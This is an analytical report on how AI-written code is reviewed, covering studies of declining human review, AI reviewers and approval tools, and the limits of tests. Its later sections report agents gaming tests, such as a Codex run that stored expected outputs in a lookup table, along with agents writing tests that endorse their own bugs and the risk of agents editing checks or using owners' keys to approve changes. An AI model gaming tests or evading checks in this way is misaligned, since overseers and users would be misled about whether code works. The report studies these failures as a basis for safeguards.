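The number of pull requests tripled, and people reviewed more than twice as many as before, though a smaller share of the total. Almost all the extra reviews were quick approvals. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

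Reviewers didn't go easier on AI-written code either. He et al. compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company set its target, the two kinds were equally likely to get a human review. The AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers spent longer understanding them than getting them fixed.

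Reverts didn't rise as human review thinned out. In terms of the decision rule, this could have happened in several ways. The models may have written better code, which lowers *p*. Human reviewers may never have caught much, so *d* was already low and the lost review was worth little. Or the AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. The company's records can't separate these explanations because it introduced all the changes at about the same time. Another company deciding whether to copy it would want to know which is true. If the AI reviewers were catching the problems, for instance, dropping human review without installing them would be a mistake.

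This company is also unusual because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new repositories, where AI raised output most. He and his colleagues regard its productivity gains as an upper bound for the industry.

### Human review in public projects

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars and found that 61% had no recorded review. Of those with a review, 59% were reviewed only by agents, 10% only by people and 31% by both. (The paper gives the last share as 40.34%, but its count of 4,034 out of 12,975 comes to 31%.) Overall, 16% of the pull requests had a recorded review by a person.

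The 61% figure for agent-written changes with no review depends heavily on which projects the agents were working in. In repositories where the sample included both agent-written and human-written changes, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent-written changes and 30.8% of the human-written ones. Only 29% of the agent-written changes in those repositories had no review, compared with 74% in the other repositories, a figure calculated by subtraction. The 61% also covers a single period, so it isn't evidence of a decline in review.

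People review agent-written changes differently from human-written ones. When an agent wrote the change, 26% of the human comments were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% when a human wrote it. A person giving such an instruction may have studied the code closely or may only have seen that a check failed.

Agarwal and colleagues followed projects over time and found that human review of agent-written changes became more common, contrary to the forecasts. They sampled 3,000 public repositories that contained both agent-written and human-written changes, and collected the full history up to February 2026 of the 2,860 they could retrieve. In May 2025, 34% of the repositories with agent-written changes merged all of them without human review. By February 2026, 13% did. Across all merged agent-written changes, the unreviewed share fell from over 50%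 to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of roughly 14% for human-written ones. The median time to merge agents' changes rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours, still shorter than the roughly eight hours for people's changes.

So maintainers who had at first merged agents' work without review came to treat it much like anyone else's. The figures below bear on how independent that review was. They show who took part in reviews of merged changes, averaged across projects over the whole period.

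| People who took part | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agent-written changes get more or less independent human review than human-written ones depends on whether the person who ran the agent counts as an independent reviewer. If the agent is treated as the author, that person counts, and 65.5% of agent-written changes had an independent human reviewer, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the agent is treated as a tool, that person is checking their own work, and the share for agent-written changes drops to 25.4%.

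Both readings are valid, and which is better depends on the purpose of the review. A programmer reviewing her own agent's code didn't write it, so she can look at it fresh and may well find faults. But her review doesn't protect against a malicious insider or spread knowledge through the team.

Review counts also don't show how much attention each review gets, and the evidence on that from public projects is less favorable. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' changes, across 11,429 reviews. Between their earliest and their most experienced reviews of agents' work, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines. In the same repositories over the same period, approval of human-written changes fell, and the agents' pull requests didn't get smaller, so a general loosening of standards or simpler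 changes can't easily explain the shift.

The paper interprets this as habituation, which psychologists have also found in people who supervise reliable machines. Improving models could also explain the increase, but it tracked each reviewer's experience rather than the date, which counts against that explanation. Reviewers may also have learned what to look for, or how to give agents better instructions, and so needed fewer comments to reach a sound decision. We can't tell whether reviewers became careless or more efficient without knowing how many faults they missed.

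Agarwal and colleagues describe this result as the opposite of their own. The two are compatible, though, because one concerns whether anyone reviewed a change and the other concerns how regular reviewers handled the changes they reviewed. Humans may now review more of the agents' changes but check each one less carefully. *Habituation at the Gate* also reports that the time changes waited for review grew 3.5-fold while comments declined, which would happen if reviewers had long queues and hurried through them.

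*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers a longer period, from early 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, in 42 busy open-source repositories for AI research and development. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by about half, while the amount of code submitted by the typical regular contributor rose by 183%. Together, these figures suggest that reviewers wrote perhaps 40% more comments per contributor but spread them over nearly three times as much code.

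### What the records leave out

All of these studies use traces such as comments and approvals to infer whether anyone read a change. A maintainer who reads a change carefully, finds nothing wrong and merges it may leave no trace except the merge. Duma and colleagues can't distinguish such changes from ones nobody read, so they classify all pull requests without comments as unreviewed and warn that someone may have inspected some of them silently. Their 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of changes nobody looked at.

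Counts of human review can also be too high, because people can approve or comment without reading the code. Duma and colleagues count a comment consisting of "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review, because their annotators often couldn't agree on where such remarks ended and real evaluation began. If people keep approving code but read less of it, a study that counts approvals as reading will miss the decline.

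AI reviewers make comment counts even harder to interpret. They wrote about half of all comments at the company that He and colleagues studied, and including those comments would have made discussion appear to increase while human comments became scarcer. Likewise, Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews involve more comments is evidence of more human effort only to the extent that people wrote them.

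Researchers also cannot reliably tell who wrote the code. Agarwal and colleagues identify agents by account names, branch names and similar marks, and treat everything else as human, so a programmer who pastes in a model's code under her own name counts as a human author. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of its study period and describes that as a minimum. As more AI-written code is counted as human-written, the two groups will look more alike in the data even if reviewers treat AI-written and human-written code differently. This may explain some of the convergence in both studies.

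Public projects also differ from companies. Their contributors are often strangers, so maintainers have more reason to check submissions, and a volunteer who runs a small project alone has no colleague to ask for a review. Companies know who writes their code and can order people to review it or to stop reviewing it. Neither the 61% nor the 13% is a good basis for predicting a bank's behavior.

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking people what they do. In a vendor-linked survey of 377 people, published by the engineering-management outlet LeadDev, 47% said they have agents review their own code. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes. Companies that sell AI tools or reviews of AI code have an interest in such numbers, and people may not judge their own understanding well. Even so, few respondents said they were very confident, although they risked nothing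 by saying so.

### Better code, lower stakes or too much of it

The records show human review ranging from careful reading to no involvement at all, but we can't calculate the exact share of each level from them. At He and colleagues' company in April 2026, about a fifth of pull requests had a human comment, which is reasonable evidence that somebody read at least part of the change. About half had an approval without a comment, so the reviewer may have read all, some or none of the change. Nearly a third had no human review, though the developer who ran the agent may have read the code before submitting it.

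Better code doesn't appear to be the main reason for the decline. If it were, AI-written changes should have lost human review first, and lost more of it with each new model. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes were as likely as others to get a human reviewer. In the 42 AI research repositories, comments per line also fell for changes with no trace of AI. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample, maintainers became less willing to merge agents' code unreviewed while the models improved a great deal. *Habituation at the Gate* provides the main evidence that trust plays a part, because reviewers' approval rates rose for agents' changes but not for people's.

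Risk has a clearer influence, mainly on which changes people skip reviewing. Among projects that merge some changes unreviewed, Agarwal and colleagues found no human review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactoring changes (which reorganise code without altering what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the figure was between 8% and 14% whatever the type. Maintainers seem to choose which of the agents' changes to review by how much damage a mistake could do, which matches the decision rule.

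It is less certain that they have sorted it correctly. A test that checks the wrong thing can pass faulty code for years, and passing tests are one of the main reasons people give for not reading the rest of the code. That suggests tests should be among the last things people stop reading, even though they look safe to skip because a faulty test doesn't affect users right away.

The volume of changes best explains why human review thinned overall. It accounts for the fall in comments on both human-written and AI-written code, since both wait in the same queue. It also fits the behavior of the typical reviewer at He and colleagues' company, who kept writing about as many comments as before and approved the extra changes without commenting. Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data, has the same problem on a smaller scale. It has a backlog of 500 open changes, so its reviewers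 have to ration their effort. At half an hour per change, reviewing the backlog would take one person more than six working weeks, and new changes would keep arriving during that time.

Programmers mostly blame poor code review on the amount of code they have to review. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to help analyse a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and forum threads about code review, then traced by hand the causes and effects the writers described. The writers usually say that overloaded reviewers skim or lose the motivation to review well. Many add that AI-written code looks so polished that it makes them less wary, while others say its inconsistency makes them more suspicious and therefore slower. These are opinions, some from companies that sell review tools, and a model may have written some of the posts. The researchers present their findings as hypotheses to test.

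When there are too many changes to review, the queue can grow or reviewers can read less, depending partly on what managers reward. Across the 718 firms that Chen and Stratton studied, reviews took longer after the firms adopted agents, and the extra code led to little extra finished work. The company that He and colleagues studied had told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged, so delays in review made the target harder to meet. Towards the end of the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

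## Review by other AI models

When people approve changes without comment or don't look at them at all, finding faults is left to automated checkers and AI reviewers (language models that read a change and report suspected problems). Anthropic's Claude Code team has published an unusually detailed account of working this way. Wang and co-authors think it is better to ask what could go wrong with a change and which check should catch it than to ask whether a human read the code.

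### One change's route through the checks

Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests on the code it has just written, and a second agent reviews the diff without seeing the conversation in which Claude wrote the code.

A case described at techtrenches.dev suggests why the fresh context matters. For users with read-only access, one condition in a program hid a message's like and dislike buttons, which save data, and its copy button, which doesn't. The model that wrote this condition defended it twice when reviewing its own work. The developer eventually split the condition in two, which neither reviewer had suggested because they were debating whether the condition was correct, not whether one condition should control both kinds of button. A reviewer with a fresh context doesn't see the first agent's justifications, but it can still accept the same mistaken design.

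Once the pull request is open, the automated checkers have to pass, and several agents search the change for bugs in parallel. Other agents then vote on each suspected bug, and the author receives those that survive the vote, in order of severity. According to Anthropic, a review takes about 20 minutes on average, and larger changes get more agents. Cat Wu of Anthropic told O'Reilly that the company plotted the number of agents against the number of bugs they found, and chose a setting that found a very high share of the bugs.

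新智元's *Claude能自己批代码了！8个月前还说那是人的事* (2026) retells one of Anthropic's demonstrations. A busy server can tell a program how long to wait before trying again, either as a number of seconds or as a date. The code under review handled only a number, so if the server sent a date, the conversion would fail, the wait would become zero, and the program would send requests non-stop until it overwhelmed the server. The AI reviewer traced the value through related files to confirm that this could happen before reporting it. A human reviewer would have needed to know that the protocol allows dates.

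A separate security review follows, and an unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge. A classifier model then rates the risk of the change and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's comparison of the team's process with his own, lists billing, the auto-updater and the files that configure the automated checks as the parts that always need a person. These are sensible choices, because a faulty updater can prevent the company from delivering the repair, and an agent that can edit the checks can switch them off.

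The team's managers also want people involved for reasons not tied to particular files. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), Fiona Fung, the team's engineering director, asks for lawyers to judge legal risk, experts to review security-sensitive code, and product managers and designers to judge whether a feature is good. She expects the list to change as models improve.

When reviewers find a problem, an agent often fixes it before the author returns, as Osmani (2026) explains in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*. This cycle can repeat many times because each fix may introduce new faults, and a reviewer that looks beyond the diff can always find something in the older code around it. InfoQ reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Its reviewer now stops after three rounds and prompts the author to rethink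 the change. Lecture slides on cross-model review from the University of Texas at Austin add that a change shouldn't count as approved just because it reached the last round, and that a person should decide any remaining dispute.

### Fewer reverts, for several possible reasons

While the team's merges more than doubled between June and September 2026, the share it reverted fell by over 40%. This fall does not isolate the effect of less human review, because newer models may have written better code and the AI reviewers may have improved. The team also invested heavily in ways to undo mistakes quickly, such as flags that turn off a new feature without removing its code. Engineers can respond to a failure by turning off a flag instead of reverting the code, so better flags can lower the revert share even if failures are just as common.

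The share of changes a team reverts also depends on its mix of risky and routine changes. Suppose a team reverts 5% of its risky changes and 1% of its routine ones. In June it merges 500 of each and reverts 30, or 3%. By September agents are producing many more routine changes, so it merges 500 risky and 2,000 routine ones and reverts 45, or 1.8%. The share reverted has fallen by 40%, although neither kind of change has become safer.

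Any of these improvements could also hide harm from reduced human review. If human review used to catch some faults, reducing it would increase reverts while better models decreased them, and the published figure would show only the net result. The company that sells the AI reviewer also chose which months and measures to publish.

A team could isolate the effect of human review by choosing at random which routine changes need a human reader, then comparing failures in the two groups over the same period. If unread changes caused a serious failure 1% of the time and reading cut this to 0.7%, the team would need about 15,000 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Honeycomb, at 70 merges a day, would need more than a year and a half to collect that many. Anthropic was merging about 17,000 changes a weekday into its main repository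 in early September, so it could collect enough within days if most of them were routine.

When Anthropic released its AI reviewer in March 2026, it reported that the share of its pull requests receiving substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%. The reviewer found issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes of under 50 lines. These figures don't measure how many of the issues would have harmed users, or how many serious bugs the reviewer missed.

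Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true rate of false alarms may be higher, because an engineer who disagrees with a comment can ignore it without marking it. Other tools have done much worse. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites a large study in which developers acted on 60% of human reviewers' comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of AI reviewers' comments, depending on the tool.

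### A third of the bugs behind past incidents

Anthropic has also tested its reviewer on bugs that caused past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. The company's *When AI builds itself* reports that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of those bugs before release. This is more informative than a count of the reviewer's comments, because every one of these bugs caused an incident.

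The result supports adding an AI reviewer to the existing checks, because the reviewer caught a third of these bugs, all of which had escaped the checks that Anthropic used at the time. The result is much weaker evidence for removing people. The AI reviewer missed about two thirds of the bugs in the sample, and it might also have missed some of the bugs that human reviewers caught, which aren't in the sample because they never caused an incident.

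Under the decision rule, reading the code in the invented online shop, where one change in ten had a serious defect, saved more than it cost as long as that rate stayed above 6.7%. An AI reviewer that caught a third of the defects would lower the rate to that threshold. Whether a person should still read the code then depends on which defects are left. If the AI reviewer mostly catches the simple mistakes that people also catch, a human reader will find fewer than 30% of the remaining defects and cost more than she saves. Her reading may still be worth the hour if people and models notice different defects.

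A failure at Anthropic shows how much a reviewer depends on information from outside the diff. In March 2026 the company changed Claude Code to save money by clearing the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept clearing the reasoning at every later step of the session, and users complained that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the change had passed several human and automated reviews, as well as tests and internal use by staff. Anthropic fixed the bug 15 days after releasing the change.

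Anthropic later reran its reviewer on the faulty change. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the other relevant repositories to read, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. So a newer model with more context could have prevented the failure. But the investigators already knew where the bug was, which made it easier to choose the right repositories. Similarly, the human reviewer in the free-shipping example could ask about the invoices only because he knew they existed.

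According to paddo, the Claude Code team now turns every past incident into a test case for its AI reviewer, and keeps a new model, tool or set of instructions only if it raises the reviewer's score. Hardly any company tests its human reviewers this way. The AI reviewer may improve mainly at catching kinds of failure that have happened before, as students who practised on planted images improved most at finding similar targets. The fairest test would use incidents that happened after the team last adjusted the reviewer.

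### AI-only review in public projects

Chowdhury and colleagues provide some evidence from outside the companies that sell these tools. They searched AIDev, the public collection from 2025, for agent-written pull requests with review comments, took 3,109 of them, and compared outcomes by who had reviewed them. No AI reviewer working alone formally approved or rejected a change in this sample, so the comparison covers the 2,456 pull requests where reviewers had only left comments.

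| Reviewers | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 281 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| More AI than human | 117 | 63% | 15% | 22% |
| Equal numbers | 604 | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| More human than AI | 278 | 68% | 15% | 17% |
| Human only | 1,176 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

The researchers conclude that AI reviewers can't effectively replace people, but their data can't support that conclusion because reviewers weren't assigned at random. The gap between merge rates of 45% and 68% is too large to be chance, but it could reflect which changes each kind of reviewer comments on. An AI reviewer comments automatically on every change it receives, while a maintainer comments when a change seems worth her time. Changes that nobody wants are therefore more likely to get only an AI reviewer's comments, and they would have gone unmerged anyway.

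Selection alone can produce a gap of this size. In a hypothetical project where reviews have no effect, maintainers merge 80% of the 600 changes they want and 20% of the 400 they don't. People review 75% of the wanted changes and 25% of the unwanted ones, and only AI reviews the rest. Maintainers would then merge 69% of the changes that people reviewed and 40% of the changes that only AI reviewed.

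The rows for mixed human and AI review fit this explanation. Maintainers merged 63% of the changes where AI reviewers outnumbered people, close to the figure for human review alone. Having any person involved seems to matter more than the balance between people and AI, as one would expect if a human comment mainly signals interest.

Merge rate is also a doubtful measure of review quality. A reviewer that exposes a serious bug may lead a maintainer to reject the change, which helps the project but lowers the merge rate. Judging the reviewers would require knowing how many faults remained in the merged changes.

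Chowdhury and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the comments. For the 98 changes that were reviewed only by AI and then closed by maintainers, they counted the comments containing words associated with important problems, such as crashes and security flaws. In 60% of these changes, no more than 30% of the comments contained such words, and the researchers attribute the abandoned changes to the noise from the other comments. But they didn't score the comments on the 127 AI-only reviewed changes that maintainers merged, and those comments may have been just as noisy. A keyword count can also miss an important problem described in other words, such as a wrong total.

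Some of the reviewers weren't language models in the usual sense. The most common reviewer among the closed changes, with 36 of the 98, was the account that posts alerts from GitHub's code scanning, which relies largely on fixed rules. The study is therefore good evidence that many automated comments in 2025 were of little use to maintainers, but weaker evidence about the AI reviewers of late 2026.

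### When reviewers miss the same bugs

A company that doesn't trust one AI reviewer can run several. How much this helps depends on whether they miss different bugs. If each of two reviewers misses a share *m* of defects, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

A correlation of 0 means that knowing which defects one reviewer missed does not help predict which ones the other missed, and a correlation of 1 means that they miss exactly the same defects. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of defects. If their misses are independent, 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of defects get past both. If the correlation is 0.6, the share rises to 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21, or 21.6%. The second reviewer then catches 28% of what the first one missed, compared with 70% if their misses were independent.

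Adding more reviewers of the same kind may catch almost no additional defects. A correlation of 0.6 could arise if a model misses the same 20.5% of defects on every run and a random 12% of the others each time. The table shows the share of defects that all the reviewers miss.

| Number of reviewers | Independent misses | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.6% |
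| 5 | 0.2% | 20.5% |

At the shop, where one change in ten has a serious defect that would cost $5,000, a second review from the same model would prevent an average loss of $42 per change, which is more than the $20 the review costs. A third review would prevent only $5, so it would not be worth buying. If the reviews missed defects independently of each other, the third would prevent about $32 and would be worth buying.

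Voting can't solve this problem, because the voters only consider what the searching agents have already reported. Suppose those agents report 70 of 100 real bugs, along with 70 false alarms, and three voters decide each case by majority. If each voter independently accepts a real bug 90% of the time and a false alarm 20% of the time, about 68 real bugs and 7 false alarms remain on the list. The vote removes most of the false alarms, but it also discards about two real bugs, and the 30 that nobody reported are still in the code. Voting may explain much of Anthropic's low rate of incorrect findings, but that rate doesn't measure how many bugs the searching agents missed.

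As paddo points out, Claude writes most of the code in the Claude Code team's published process, and all the reviewers are Claude too. His own experiments suggest that a model repeats its failures. He gives models real programming tasks from the past and checks their work with the tests that came with the original fix. Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one task in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol kept leaving out the same instruction to users, even when he had it spend more effort. Sonnet, a smaller Claude model, never left it out in 80 runs.

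These tests measure how models write code, but a model may catch a mistake in review that it would make when writing. The tests suggest that different companies' models are only partly independent, since all the models tested failed the same task.

### Adding a second company's model

For his own projects, paddo has a model from another company (OpenAI's Codex, xAI's Grok or Google's Gemini) review changes that Claude has already reviewed. Claude then checks the model's findings against the code. His log for 20 September to 27 October 2026 contains 597 reports from these models. He could match 51 of them to a change that Claude had reviewed earlier. Of those 51 reports, 45 described at least one bug that Claude accepted as real, and 29 described a serious one.

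Some of the bugs could cost a company money or customers. Codex and Grok each noticed that the program could count a refund twice if the payment service was slow to respond. Another flaw let one user read another user's files by disguising the slashes in a file path. A third would have let any web page shut down the app.

The log's count of 29 out of 51 is weaker evidence than it appears, and paddo discloses most of the reasons. The 29 reviews found 44 serious bugs, but in only about ten changes, and one large change accounts for 12 of the 29. He had set Claude to medium effort. Some of the bugs were new, because he had added code between the two reviews. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and he checked only a sample.

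The log also lacks a comparison with a second review by Claude. Even with the large blind spot in the table above, running the same model again catches 28% of the defects that the first run missed, so another run of Claude might have found some of what Codex and Grok found. A controlled study would take changes with known defects that Claude had missed once, give half to Claude again and half to another company's model, and spend the same amount on each. People who didn't know which model had produced a finding would judge whether it was right. In paddo's log, Claude judged the findings, so it may have rejected reports of real bugs that it can't recognise.

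The main drawback is false alarms. Claude judged about one in four of the other models' findings to be wrong, and an agent that acts on a wrong finding can break working code. Still, a second model is cheap compared with an hour of a programmer's time, and it doesn't need to be independent to be worth $20. For a company that already relies on one AI reviewer, trying a different model seems a better use of money than a third or fourth run of the same one.

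### From commenting to approving

Many companies still use AI reviewers as a first filter. Huxiu's *Anthropic通过Marlin项目用1000名软件工程师训练Claude Code提升代码质量* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, completed 131,246 AI reviews across 5,169 repositories in a month. The reviews cost an average of $1.19 each, far below Anthropic's $15 to $25, partly because small changes go to cheaper models. The AI reviewers look for obvious bugs and security risks. People decide questions about design and effects on other systems, and they can overrule the AI reviewers.

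Intercom, which makes customer-service software, lets AI approve some changes. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* reports that over 19% of Intercom's pull requests merge with no human reviewer. Intercom reverts 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. The tenfold difference probably means that people and models are doing different work, since He and colleagues found that reverts per pull request fell by only about a fifth as AI use grew. Intercom also observes that all its past outages followed changes that a person had approved. Human approval therefore doesn't always prevent outages, but if people used to approve every change, any outage caused by a change would have followed human approval.

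Anthropic has also moved toward letting AI approve code. In March 2026 it said that its AI reviewer would not approve pull requests because that was "still a human call". On 23 November it released a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) describes it as an attempt to relieve the shortage of reviewers. One agent reviews changes and another fixes them, but the fixer can't approve its own work. A third part, Approvals, can approve a change on Claude's behalf where the company's rules allow it.

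A file sets how many people must approve changes to each part of the program, and where Claude may approve them. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* warns that a change can merge without review by an independent person in several ways. If the rules require one person, the author can be that person. If they require nobody, a change written by an agent can merge without anyone seeing it. GitHub may also count Claude's approval as the one approval that GitHub itself requires. Claude can approve a change that no AI reviewer has read, unless the company requires a successful review first.

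A company can therefore lose its protection against insiders without deciding to. Training material from Anthropic recommends giving every part of the program a human owner whose approval GitHub requires, and cancelling approvals when someone adds new code. It also advises keeping the owners' passwords and keys away from agents, since an agent with them could approve a change in the owner's name. Anyone who can merge a rules file into the main version of the program can turn Approvals on, so a company that wants two people to approve changes to its billing code should also require two people to approve changes to that file.

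## Tests, automated analysis and staged release

Automated checkers cost far less than a programmer's time or an AI reviewer, so a company can run them on every change, however many its agents produce. Some also provide guarantees that reading the code can't. How much confidence a pass justifies depends on the kind of checker and, for tests, on who wrote them and what the writer had seen.

### What a pass means

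| Checker | What it examines | What it reports | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type checker | The code, without running it | Code that uses one kind of data where it needs another | The code contains no such mix-up, unless the language's rules have gaps |
| Static analyser | The code, without running it | Patterns that often cause faults, such as a password written into the code | The tool recognised no such pattern |
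| Example-based test | One input and its expected answer | A different answer | The code gives the expected answer for that input |
| End-to-end test | A user's whole task in the running program, such as buying something | The step that failed | That one route through the program works |
| Property test | A rule that should always hold, and thousands of generated inputs | An input that breaks the rule | No input tried so far breaks the rule |
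| Differential test | An old and a new system with the same inputs | Inputs that give different results | The systems agree on those inputs, perhaps because they share a mistake |
| Fuzzer | The program, with huge numbers of random or altered inputs | Inputs that cause a crash or set off another alarm | No input tried so far sets off an alarm |

A type checker can rule out a class of fault, because it examines every line and its result holds for every input. But the class is narrow. At the online shop, `order_total > 50` and `order_total >= 50` both compare two numbers, so a type checker accepts either. Most static analysers only search for faults, missing some and raising false alarms. A few can rule out a class such as division by zero, though these usually raise more false alarms. The other five checkers run the program, so they find only faults that show up on the inputs they try.

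*How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends end-to-end tests for teams that can invest in only one kind of test. An agent can pass every test of a small piece of code and still break the checkout, whereas an end-to-end test checks whether a customer can complete a purchase. But tests of small pieces are faster and fail at random less often. Random failures matter more with agents, which learn to rerun the test instead of fixing the code.

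### A property test, step by step

Suppose the shop saves a basket as one line of text by joining the product names with commas, and later splits the line at the commas to get the names back:

```
def encode(names):
    return ",".join(names)

def decode(text):
    return text.split(",")
```

An example-based test might encode a basket of tea and milk as `tea,milk`, decode it, and check that the same two products come back. A property test uses a rule that should hold for every basket, `decode(encode(names)) == names`, and a testing library generates thousands of lists of names to look for one that breaks it.

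This code breaks the rule in two ways. A product called "salt, fine" comes back as two products, and an empty basket comes back containing one product with no name. The programmer didn't have to think of either case. Osmani recommends property tests for agents' code because the generated inputs don't depend on the assumptions of the agent that wrote it.

The agent may still choose the rule and the range of inputs. If it tells the library to build names from letters alone, the test will never try a name with a comma. Incorrect code can also satisfy the rule. Two functions that return their input unchanged would pass, although they save nothing as text. An encoder that reversed the order of the products would also pass if the decoder reversed it again, but any other program reading the saved line would get the wrong order.

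### What 10,000 passes prove

If a program fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* random inputs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with an unbroken run of passes, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If code passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 0.03%. A service that handles a million requests a day could still fail up to 300 times a day at that rate. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure.

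The bound holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. The faulty version of OpenSSL would have passed a test of ten million heartbeat messages from honest senders, because honest senders state the right length, but attackers choose their inputs. A fuzzer that varied the stated length would have triggered Heartbleed almost immediately, though it would have needed a way to detect that the server was reading memory it shouldn't, because the server usually didn't crash.

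Random testing has found faults even in software that programmers trust. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs to test compilers. Yang, Chen and colleagues used it to find and report more than 325 previously unknown bugs over three years. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code. More recently, SemiAnalysis' *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit* described three days of fuzzing with help from AI agents, which found 40 programs that NVIDIA's ptxas compiler translated wrongly. A week later the number was about 80, although some of these errors probably had the same cause.

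### When one model writes both the code and the tests

Tests find faults only if their expected results are correct. Suppose an agent writes `order_total > 50` for the shop and then tests its own code. It may read that line, conclude that postage should be charged on an order of exactly 50 euros, and write a test that checks for this. The test passes, and it will fail if anybody corrects the code.

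Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how well models' tests detect faults in the models' own code. They had five models solve short Python tasks, kept the faulty solutions, and asked the same models to write tests. Tests written in the same conversation, after the faulty code, detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a fresh conversation from the task description alone. Detection barely improved when a model saw the description alongside the code or was asked to reason step by step first.

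Coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, averaged over 95% for every model in both set-ups, even though the tests missed most of the faults. In many cases, the tests written from the description alone triggered the faults less frequently than the others did, so their advantage probably came from checking for the right answers. The models were small, and the researchers picked faults that were hard to expose with the standard tests for each task, so larger models may do better on ordinary faults.

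*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code exposed the bug. This figure can't be compared directly with the 14%, which is a share of faults rather than tests. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to write more tests that counted the buggy behavior as correct, so using a more capable model may not solve the problem.

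An agent can also fit its code to tests that somebody else wrote. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 30 programs, ranging from a small data reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not tests that combined those features in ways the written requirements already covered. Nearly all the agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and the versions in the study are no longer current.

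The most extreme case was a C compiler. OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an established compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its program recognised each test program and printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. These tests checked the output of whole programs, so end-to-end tests are also easy to game if the agent can see a fixed list of them.

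Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database handled each kind of query correctly and passed every visible test, but it passed only 35% of the hidden tests, which combined different kinds of query. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results "reward hacking". The term suggests cheating, but *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones doesn't by itself prove that an agent cheated. For a customer, it makes little difference whether it did, because the passing tests were misleading either way.

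### Did Claude's C compiler memorise its tests?

In early 2026 Anthropic published a compiler that agents had written with almost no human help. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. Carlini's main job was to improve the tests, because an agent with a faulty test would solve the wrong problem. When the agents got stuck on Linux, he had GCC compile most of the files and Claude's compiler the rest. If the system then failed, the bug was in the files Claude's compiler had handled.

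Critics concluded that the agents had written the compiler to pass its tests. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* asserts that the compiler "hard-codes values to satisfy the test suite". Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, was more cautious in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He saw signs that the agents had optimised for passing tests rather than for general use. His most specific example was that the compiler "appears" to hard-code what its tests need instead of reading system headers, the files that describe the functions an operating system provides.

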